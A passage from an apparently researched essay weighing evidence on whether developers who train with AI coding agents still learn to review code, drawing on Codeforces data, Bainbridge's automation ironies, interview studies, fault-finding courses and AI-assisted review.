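def best_sum(numbers):
    best = current = 0
    for n in numbers:
        current = max(0, current + n)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
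```

For the list 2, −1, 3, the function correctly returns 4. For −3, −1, −2, it returns 0 instead of −1. Codeforces rejects the program, and the user finds the mistake and submits a correct version ten minutes later. Another user pastes the problem into an AI assistant and submits its correct solution immediately. Their records differ on all three of Yao's measures:

| Measure | Writes the code alone | Submits the AI's solution |
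|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | No | Yes |
| Attempts needed | 2 | 1 |
| Retries within 30 minutes of a failure | 1 | 0 |

Yao combines the measures into a single score, with similar weights for each. A higher score means that someone's practice looks more AI-assisted.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, practice changed most among users who had entered their first rated contest after GitHub Copilot's launch in June 2021. The share of problems they solved on the first attempt rose by 5.9 percentage points more than it did among users who had started between 2015 and 2018. They also began to need fewer attempts and to make fewer quick retries.

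### Contests that forbid AI

A high score could come from someone who lets AI replace practice, or from someone who asks AI to explain a method and then writes a correct solution. To distinguish between them, Yao uses the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for individuals. Organisers supervise the finals in person and bar contestants from using their own devices or getting outside help. The qualifying rounds generally restrict outside help too, so people who can't solve problems without AI are unlikely to reach the finals.

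Yao matched finalists to their Codeforces accounts and estimated this equation separately for finalists and for other users:

rating change = α + θ × AI-style score + γ × earlier rating

The rating change is a user's average rating after ChatGPT's release minus the average before it. The equation controls for the earlier rating, so θ describes differences among users who started at a similar level. A θ of −12 means each additional point on the AI-style score was associated with a rating change 12 points lower.

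| First rated contest | θ for finalists | θ for other users |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| 2019–June 2021 | −0.2 | −10.7 |
| June 2021–2024 | +13.7 | −23.1 |
| All users | −2.4 | −12.2 |

The estimates cover 1,407 finalists and 5,283 other users. None of the estimates for finalists is statistically significant, but all except the first are significant for other users. Among other users, those with an AI-style score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, about 6% of the average gain of 300. Yao interprets this to mean that the other users include many people who let AI replace practice, while the qualifying rounds removed such people from the finalists.

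Yao used the ICPC finals to test skill without AI. The study examined whether contestants whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-style pattern were on teams that solved more problems at the finals between 2023 and 2025, adjusting for university, year and earlier rating. Among contestants who had started after Copilot's launch, a shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8.

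That association was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), though it differed significantly from the one among contestants who had started in 2015–2018 (p = 0.028). It comes from only 67 people, whose scores also depended on their two teammates. A more cautious method of accounting for shared team scores raised the p-value for the difference between the two groups to 0.18. At the IOI, where contestants compete alone, the association was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

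### Other explanations for the same traces

Some of Yao's own checks cast doubt on whether AI caused the change in practice. Users who joined between 2019 and June 2021, before Copilot or ChatGPT came out, practised much like the newest users at the same stage of their careers. The newest users were no more likely than the 2015–2018 group to solve the easiest problems on the first attempt, even though AI would be most likely to solve those. The gap between these two groups was largest on fairly hard problems. Yao concludes that AI alone doesn't explain the shift.

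Other habits would produce similar patterns. Someone who tests a program thoroughly before submitting it will often succeed on the first attempt, but so will someone who copies a published solution, and only the tester is practising a skill that reviewers need. Yao found that before AI tools existed, higher-rated users had slightly lower AI-style scores, so the score isn't just a measure of skill, though this finding doesn't rule out copying.

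Yao found no association between smaller gains and a shift towards the AI-style pattern in users' own practice, among those outside the finals. We would expect one if AI were slowing people's progress. People with high scores may therefore have been slower learners for some other reason, although gains among those who use AI well could also be hiding losses among the rest.

The contrast between finalists and other users is fragile too. Finalists train with coaches and teammates, which may matter more than how they use AI. Yao's analysis also left out people who had practised too little since ChatGPT's release, which removed 43% of finalists but only 34% of other users. When Yao included less active people, finalists with higher scores also gained significantly less. Ratings may also reflect help from AI during contests, because Codeforces had no rule against it until September 2024 and doesn't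 enforce its current rule. Yao calls the contrast suggestive and doesn't claim to have shown that training with AI does long-run harm.

### Contest skill and code review

Even a proven loss of contest skill would be only indirect evidence about reviewing skill. Contest programmers write short programs from precise descriptions, need no knowledge of an existing codebase, and learn from the site when a program is wrong. A reviewer often has to work out what the code is for and doesn't know whether it contains a fault.

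The two activities do overlap. The programmer has to think of a list with only negative numbers to repair the function above, and a reviewer would have to think of the same case to catch the fault. Someone who always submits an AI's correct solution gets less practice at finding such cases. Codeforces contestants can also earn points by finding an input that breaks a rival's program, which is much closer to review. But a rating doesn't show how much of a person's success came from doing this.

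### Using AI only where one can check it

Some junior developers try to protect themselves by limiting what they use AI for. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil who had between four months and about two years of experience. When deciding whether to use AI, participants cared more about whether they could check the result than about the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One engineer used AI only for things she already knew how to do. A back-end developer wouldn't trust it to configure cloud servers because he couldn't tell whether the configuration was right.

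Participants typically used AI for page layouts, simple data operations and automated tests, and made decisions about architecture and business rules themselves. A junior who kept strictly to this division would still practise unfamiliar work by hand, which should help them learn. But participants also used AI to work with external libraries they thought weren't worth studying, and some said it let them finish work in languages they hadn't mastered. They probably couldn't have checked all of that code properly.

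Two participants described breaking the rule. An intern used AI to add Google Maps to a program without understanding how the connection worked, and still felt uneasy after a colleague reviewed it. A junior developer at a financial technology company let AI implement a business rule that the developer didn't understand. The client noticed the error, and the team had to reverse operations. Three participants, including this developer, worked under deadlines or workload estimates that already assumed AI use, so companies may make the rule difficult to follow.

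The rule also depends on people knowing what they can check, but the programmers in the assertion study were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The interviews record only what people said about themselves. Nearly all participants thought AI makes developers dependent, and nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves.

In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things and now asked mainly about business rules, project conventions and design. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may need to test basic understanding deliberately, because juniors no longer ask them the questions that used to expose gaps. Code review gives seniors another chance to find those gaps. In *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Adrian Harwood, who leads research software engineering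 at the University of Manchester, describes senior engineers reviewing juniors' pull requests and pointing out problems the juniors lack the experience to see. That may teach juniors to review, but the article includes no measurements.

### Skill loss in experienced people

No published study appears to have repeatedly tested the same developers' debugging or reviewing over months or years of work with AI. Some experienced developers who have stopped writing code do report losing skill. In *Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026), a software engineer who now manages the coding agent Claude Code asks how to manage work they are forgetting how to do.

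The best measurements come from medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of endoscopists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They began using an AI system that marked possible adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but it was available only on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after.

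This is a fall of about a fifth among highly experienced people, on a task that, like review, involves looking for something easy to miss. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to colonoscopies without AI, so those patients may have had fewer adenomas. The AI also helped detect the adenomas, whereas a coding agent mainly takes over writing the code. So the result is more relevant to developers who let an AI reviewer find the faults than to those who let an agent write the code and still check it themselves.

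Lenharo also reports on accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their situation is closer to that of a developer who no longer writes code, but people who forget how to do a task don't necessarily lose the ability to judge someone else's work. The article's subtitle is about AI degrading software engineers' abilities, but the only experiment on engineers it reports is the single session with the Trio library, which tested how well they learned something new.

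Experienced people don't always lose skill when they work with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* summarises a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of their results were either good or poor. Existing expertise may help people learn from an AI's work, which would widen the gap between seniors and juniors.

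Long-term studies of software developers measure things other than skill. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of code-editor logs from 400 AI users and 400 non-users. AI users wrote much more code and also deleted more. In a separate survey, developers reported little change in their work apart from higher productivity, so people may be poor at noticing gradual changes in how they work.

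*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at one company for 28 months, by which time AI tools wrote most of their code, but focuses on output and the burden of review. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), professional engineers reported that their work had shifted modestly from writing code to checking it. Spending more time checking could make them better reviewers, but the study measured their perceptions, not their skill.

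*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closest to measuring review over time. It covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. Over time, approval of agents' code rose while approval of human-written code fell. Reviewers may have become careless, but all four agents in the study also received updates in 2025, so approving more of their code may have been justified. Researchers could test for carelessness by planting faults in some pull requests and checking whether the same reviewers catch fewer of them as the months pass.

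## Will developers trained with agents learn to review code?

The prediction that developers trained with coding agents won't learn to review comes from an argument with four premises:

1. Developers learn to review code by writing programs and repairing them.
2. Coding agents take over the writing and repairing.
3. Nothing else teaches developers the same skill.
4. People will still have to review code.

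The first three imply that developers who train with agents won't learn to review, and the fourth explains why that would matter. The conclusion that they will *never* learn follows only if writing code is the sole way to acquire the skill and agents do nearly all of the writing. If writing is just one way to learn, or if developers still do some of it, they may still learn to review, but more slowly or only where somebody teaches them.

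### Bainbridge's control rooms

The argument is much older than coding agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants where operators had controlled the process by hand. After automation, they watched a computer control it and took over when something went wrong.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, reasoned that this arrangement would erode the skills it depended on. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they get to know a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. A skilled operator who has only watched for years may have lost that skill. Yet the operator has to step in when the plant behaves abnormally, and controlling it then takes more skill than running it normally. Operators who had started on manual control could still use what they had learned. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants were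 "riding on their skills", and that later operators wouldn't have them.

The paper includes no measurements of those later operators, and some of its reasoning applies poorly to code. An operator may have only seconds or minutes to steady a plant, whereas a reviewer can leave a pull request open overnight, run the program and ask a colleague. The most applicable part is Bainbridge's argument that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that people understand and remember little of classroom teaching without practical exercises.

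Ekrem (2026), in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, makes a similar case for software. Ekrem, a developer who blogs as cekrem, compares programming with running, where reading a book about the sport won't get anyone through an ultramarathon. Botmonster Tech's *Stop writing code and you get worse at reviewing AI code* (2026) takes up the essay and adds reports from developers. In one of them, AI-written changes twice locked a database table with 300 million rows, which means that other programs had to wait to use it. A harmless-looking line can do this:

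```sql
CREATE INDEX ratings_by_product ON ratings (product_id);
```

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, this line builds an index that makes it faster to look up a product's ratings. But nobody can add or change a rating until the index is finished, which takes a moment on a small test table and possibly a very long time on 300 million rows. Adding the word `CONCURRENTLY` after `INDEX` lets customers keep posting ratings while the index is being built.

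A developer who has blocked a shop's customers this way will probably notice the missing word in an agent's code. However, another developer could learn to notice it from a colleague's account of the incident. The example shows why experiencing a mistake's consequences helps a reviewer, but not that the reviewer must have written the code.

Ekrem's essay is also about people who stop writing code, whereas trainees may never have written much. Veterans could lose a skill through lack of practice even if beginners could learn it another way.

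### Whether reviewing skill comes from writing code

ezyang (2026), in *Read Less, Steer More*, describes coaching junior developers who found that agents required much more code reading than their earlier work had. They asked how to get better at it. ezyang found the question hard, because moving from mostly writing code to reviewing other people's code all day was difficult even before AI, and there have never been enough reviewers. If writing code automatically made people good reviewers, the move would be easy.

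Research also suggests that writing code and reviewing it are partly separate skills. Pădurean and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who can write code can't necessarily debug it. Among the professionals in Peitek and colleagues' experiment, time spent on code review was associated with better performance, but time spent programming was not. Nearly everyone in such studies had learned to write code, though, so the results don't show that a person could become a good reviewer without learning to write it.

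Some findings favour the premise that writing code teaches people to review it. Programmers found faults faster in code they had written, though partly because they remembered it, and the people who learned Trio without AI had their largest lead over the AI group on debugging questions. Neither result shows whether practice at writing code makes someone better at reviewing other people's. To test that, researchers could have one group of beginners write programs and another spend the same number of hours finding faults in programs, then give both groups unfamiliar code to review.

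Writing code may help mainly because it gives people feedback. A developer who writes the average-rating function and sees 3 instead of 4.5 has to find out why. A reviewer who approves the same function may hear nothing until a customer complains months later, and by then somebody else may fix it. So people who review agents' code all day get plenty of practice at reading but learn little about what they missed. A teacher can provide that feedback by having them review code whose faults are already known.

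### How much practice agents take away

AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to a post by chief executive Sundar Pichai quoted in The Wall Street Journal. The figure doesn't show how much time developers still spend working out why a program fails.

McCreary (2026), in *I don't write code anymore*, describes giving up the work in stages after 25 years as a programmer:

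- In late 2025, McCreary used AI only for tedious code and reviewed every line.
- In early 2026, McCreary wrote the tests, including several for cases at the limits of what the code should handle, and told the AI to make them pass.
- By spring, the AI also wrote the tests, and McCreary reviewed both the tests and the code.
- By October, the AI wrote the code and the tests and reviewed the pull requests, and McCreary barely looked at the code.

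The second stage still involves much of what a reviewer does. To write tests for the average-rating function, a developer has to consider a withdrawn rating and a product with no ratings. A beginner working this way would practise finding awkward cases without writing the function. By the last stage, the developer loses that practice too. McCreary can draw on 25 years of experience, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants, but a beginner who starts at the last stage has nothing comparable. This is one programmer's account, so it doesn't show how many developers have gone that far.

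Developers can also use an agent in a way that keeps them thinking. Anthropic points to learning modes in its own Claude Code and in ChatGPT that aim to build understanding. However, Osmani argues in *Don't Outsource the Learning* that coding agents' default settings favour finishing the task. The agent writes the code and the developer accepts it, without the agent asking what the developer thinks the problem is.

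Osmani also describes an experiment in which people who had AI from the start of a task made worse decisions, even when they did the rest of the work themselves. The timing of AI use mattered more than the amount. One of Pădurean and colleagues' students reached a similar conclusion and decided to try writing the code first, ask the AI only when stuck, and use only code they understood. This plan is sensible, but the experiment Osmani describes measured decisions rather than learning. The Trio and Copilot experiments linked engaged use with better understanding but didn't show that one caused the other.

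Leaving the choice to learners has another problem. Bloem argues in *AI coding without the vibes* that students have to learn what it feels like to understand something, by being confident, meeting a question they can't answer, and gradually learning to ask themselves such questions. Students who leave everything to AI miss this and may believe they have mastered a subject when they haven't. If Bloem is right, the students who most need to change how they use an agent are the least likely to notice that they need to.

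### The comparison with compilers and calculators

Programmers lost practice at some skills when they adopted compilers, which translate languages such as C into instructions for the processor. Few C programmers now write those instructions by hand. *The Final Bottleneck* points out that C is easier to write than assembly, the older notation for processor instructions, but leaves many of the core problems unchanged. C programmers still have to choose efficient algorithms and allow for slow memory. They lost practice at writing assembly but still had to work out what a program should do and why it fails, and an agent can take over much of that work too.

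People also rarely have to review what a compiler produces, because the C program specifies precisely what should happen and compilers translate it very reliably. A request to an agent leaves much more open. For example, "Return the product's average rating" doesn't specify what to do when there are no ratings, so somebody has to check what the agent decided.

Bloem compares ignoring AI with telling a student in the 1970s to pretend that calculators didn't exist. The comparison is a good reason to teach people to use AI, but a poor guide to what happens when they stop practising. Someone who has forgotten long division can rely on a calculator because it divides correctly. Losing assembly skills did little harm for the same reason. These comparisons would be reassuring if agents became reliable enough that nobody had to check their code, but they don't show that people can learn to check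 code without practice.

### Courses built on faulty code

In *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023) designed and tested HypoCompass, which teaches people to find the cause of a fault. The student plays a teaching assistant, and language models play beginners who need help with faulty programs. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo for most of the material and GPT-4 to explain the faults.

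An exercise with the average-rating function would go roughly like this. The student first writes test inputs and sorts them by what might go wrong, such as withdrawn ratings or an empty list. A simulated beginner then presents the faulty function. The student picks a test that fails, such as 4, `None` and 5, and chooses from several explanations, which might include that the loop adds withdrawn ratings to the total or that the last line counts them when dividing. If the student picks the first, the simulated beginner expresses confusion, because the total is correctly 9. Picking the second leads the beginner to correct the last line and show the change.

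Nineteen undergraduate and graduate students with limited programming experience took a test, worked through six faulty programs with HypoCompass, and then took another test. They took both tests without HypoCompass, on programs with human-written faults that did not appear in the exercises. Scores rose by 11.7% (p = 0.033) from the first test to the second, and students finished 13.6% faster.

Students therefore showed the gain without help, which is what matters for learning. But the experiment had no comparison group, and people often do better the second time they take a similar test. The session took about an hour, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted. The tests also asked students to choose useful test cases or explain why a program was failing, whereas a reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong.

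CodeWars gives students code to check for security flaws. Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues, in *CodeWars*, tried it with 14 students at the University of Waikato and 18 at Cardiff University. The Waikato students had a list of three kinds of vulnerability and looked for them in five short programs:

- Command injection lets an attacker's text run as a command on the computer.
- A buffer overflow writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it.
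- A format string vulnerability treats an attacker's text as instructions for displaying data.

The table shows the share of students who said each program contained each vulnerability:

| Program | Written by | Command injection | Buffer overflow | Format string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 38% | 61% | 85% |
| 2 | AI | 70% | 53% (not present) | 53% |
| 3 | Person | 64% | 45% | 37% (not present) |
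| 4 | Person | 35% (not present) | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | Person | 10% (not present) | 60% | 10% (not present) |

Chaudhary and colleagues report that students were better at finding vulnerabilities in the AI-written programs, but the study's accuracy score counts only real vulnerabilities. In the second program, students reported a nonexistent buffer overflow as often as a real format string vulnerability. Averaged over the five programs, they selected 56% of the vulnerabilities that were present and 29% of those that weren't. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, close to the 0.6 in the assertion study, although the Waikato students knew which kinds of vulnerability to look for. With only 14 students, this is a rough estimate.

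The Cardiff students had no list when they examined three versions of a login page: one by a student, one by the language model DeepSeek and one by an expert who had made it secure. DeepSeek's version set no rules for passwords and didn't lock accounts after repeated failed logins. On a scale where 5 meant many errors, the students gave the student's code 3.33, the expert's 2.66 and DeepSeek's 2.43. They rated the secure version slightly worse than DeepSeek's, perhaps because missing protections are hard to notice.

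Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that CodeWars improved students' ability to identify vulnerabilities, but they didn't test students before and after the exercise or compare them with students who hadn't done it. The results show how well students found flaws during the exercise, not whether they got better. The discussions afterwards, which covered the vulnerabilities students had missed, are promising because reviewers seldom get such feedback at work.

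Pădurean and colleagues planted faults in AI-written code in the much larger course at the University of Auckland, but they didn't test whether students were better at finding faults afterwards, so the same question remains open. About 52% of students agreed that the faults were easy to find and fix. Many described the exercise as useful practice, and one compared it to solving chess puzzles. The researchers suggest testing for improvement with a comparison group that gets no planted faults.

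What a course teaches people to look for also matters. Bainbridge warned that training operators to recognise known faults doesn't prepare them for unknown ones, and recommended teaching general strategies. A student who has corrected many loops that start in the wrong place may spot another one but still overlook a missing check on who is logged in. The HypoCompass exercise, in which students think up inputs that could break a program, is closer to a general strategy. Students' scores for thinking up such inputs rose by 6.1%, compared with 15.8% for explaining faults, but they started from a higher score and students also became 23.6% faster at the task.

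These exercises cast doubt on the premise that nothing else can teach people to review, but they don't refute it. Only HypoCompass produced a measured gain, and its participants already knew some programming. The evidence is more encouraging for adding fault-finding exercises to an ordinary programming course than for replacing the course with them.

### Learning to review at work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't practical. Botmonster Tech similarly advises developers to write the riskiest 10% of the code by hand. That may suit a veteran who wants to stay in practice, but few companies would want a beginner to write risky code such as payment handling. A beginner could instead write a small, low-risk change by hand, ask an agent for the same change, and work out why the two versions differ.

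A company could also plant faults in agents' code to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge advised against the equivalent in a control room, because operators who see the computer fail more often will stop trusting it. Some distrust is part of the lesson in a course, but developers at work might waste time rechecking sound code, and the team would have to make sure no planted fault reached users.

Experienced colleagues can give juniors feedback on real code. Stokel-Walker reports that Adrian Harwood's department at the University of Manchester never gives a junior a project to do alone. Harwood wants juniors to learn "how to police the tool", which means reviewing what the AI produces and understanding why some of its choices could cause problems.

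A company could turn this into a rule that a senior developer must approve any AI-assisted change by a junior. The rule would give the team another chance to catch mistakes, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the junior anything. If an agent writes the line that locks the ratings table and the junior doesn't notice, the senior could add the missing word and approve the change without the junior learning from it. To learn what they missed, the junior could first list every problem they can find and then compare that list with the senior's. The approver should also know the relevant code or type of flaw, which seniority alone doesn't guarantee.

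Mentoring takes up the time of experienced reviewers, who were already scarce before AI, according to ezyang. It also depends on companies continuing to hire juniors. If agents do the work companies used to give beginners, fewer people may get the chance to learn on the job, however good the mentoring is. That would reduce the supply of reviewers even if the argument about lost practice is wrong.

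A fall in junior hiring wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible. Companies also hire less when borrowing is expensive or after hiring too many people in a boom. A steeper fall in junior than in senior jobs would fit the AI explanation better, but companies saving money may also cut beginners' jobs first, because beginners need training. Comparing companies in similar financial positions that adopted agents at different times would help separate the effects of AI from those of financial pressure.

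### Letting models do the reviewing

If models can review code well enough, it may not matter whether developers learn to. McCreary already leaves reviewing to AI. Osmani, Lunt and Wang, quoted by Willison (2026), describe the team behind Claude Code as using both AI and human review. Claude has reviewed and corrected most changes at least once before the team asks a person to look. For each change, the team considers what could go wrong and whether an automated check or a person is better able to catch it. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that Claude catches most routine mistakes, though Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an interest in that conclusion.

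Human review of agent-written code has become more common in public GitHub projects. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. Developers may have become more cautious after their initial enthusiasm. The GitHub records don't show how carefully anyone read the code, and the models have improved considerably since then.

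Models can find many faults. In Belozerov and colleagues' 2025 test, three models each found about 80% of the known vulnerabilities. That is higher than the detection rates in most of the experiments with people, but the code and the faults were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would test people and current models on the same changes, including correct ones, and count both missed faults and false alarms.

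Even a model that found every fault would need information about what the software is for. It could detect that the average-rating function crashes when a product has no ratings, but the shop has to decide whether to show a zero, a dash or nothing. People can make that decision without reading code. So the premise that people will still have to review code is less certain than the claim that they will have to decide what software should do.

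How much the difference matters depends on the software. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can let a model review the code and accept an occasional mistake. The team has more to lose, and some of what a reviewer needs to know about an old application may exist only in people's memories.

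Bainbridge pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't reliably check each decision, only judge whether the results seem acceptable overall. If models become much better than people at finding faults, a developer who rereads every line may add little. The developer would be more useful deciding which tests the code must pass and investigating when the results look wrong. Those tasks still require understanding how programs fail.

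Good automated review would also give people less practice at finding faults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and a junior who reviews five changes a day catches half of the faults. The junior will find one every four days on average. If a model first finds and fixes 80 of the faulty changes, and the junior still catches half of the remaining 20, they will find one every 20 days. The remaining faults will probably be harder to spot, too. Bainbridge concluded that in industrial plants, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.
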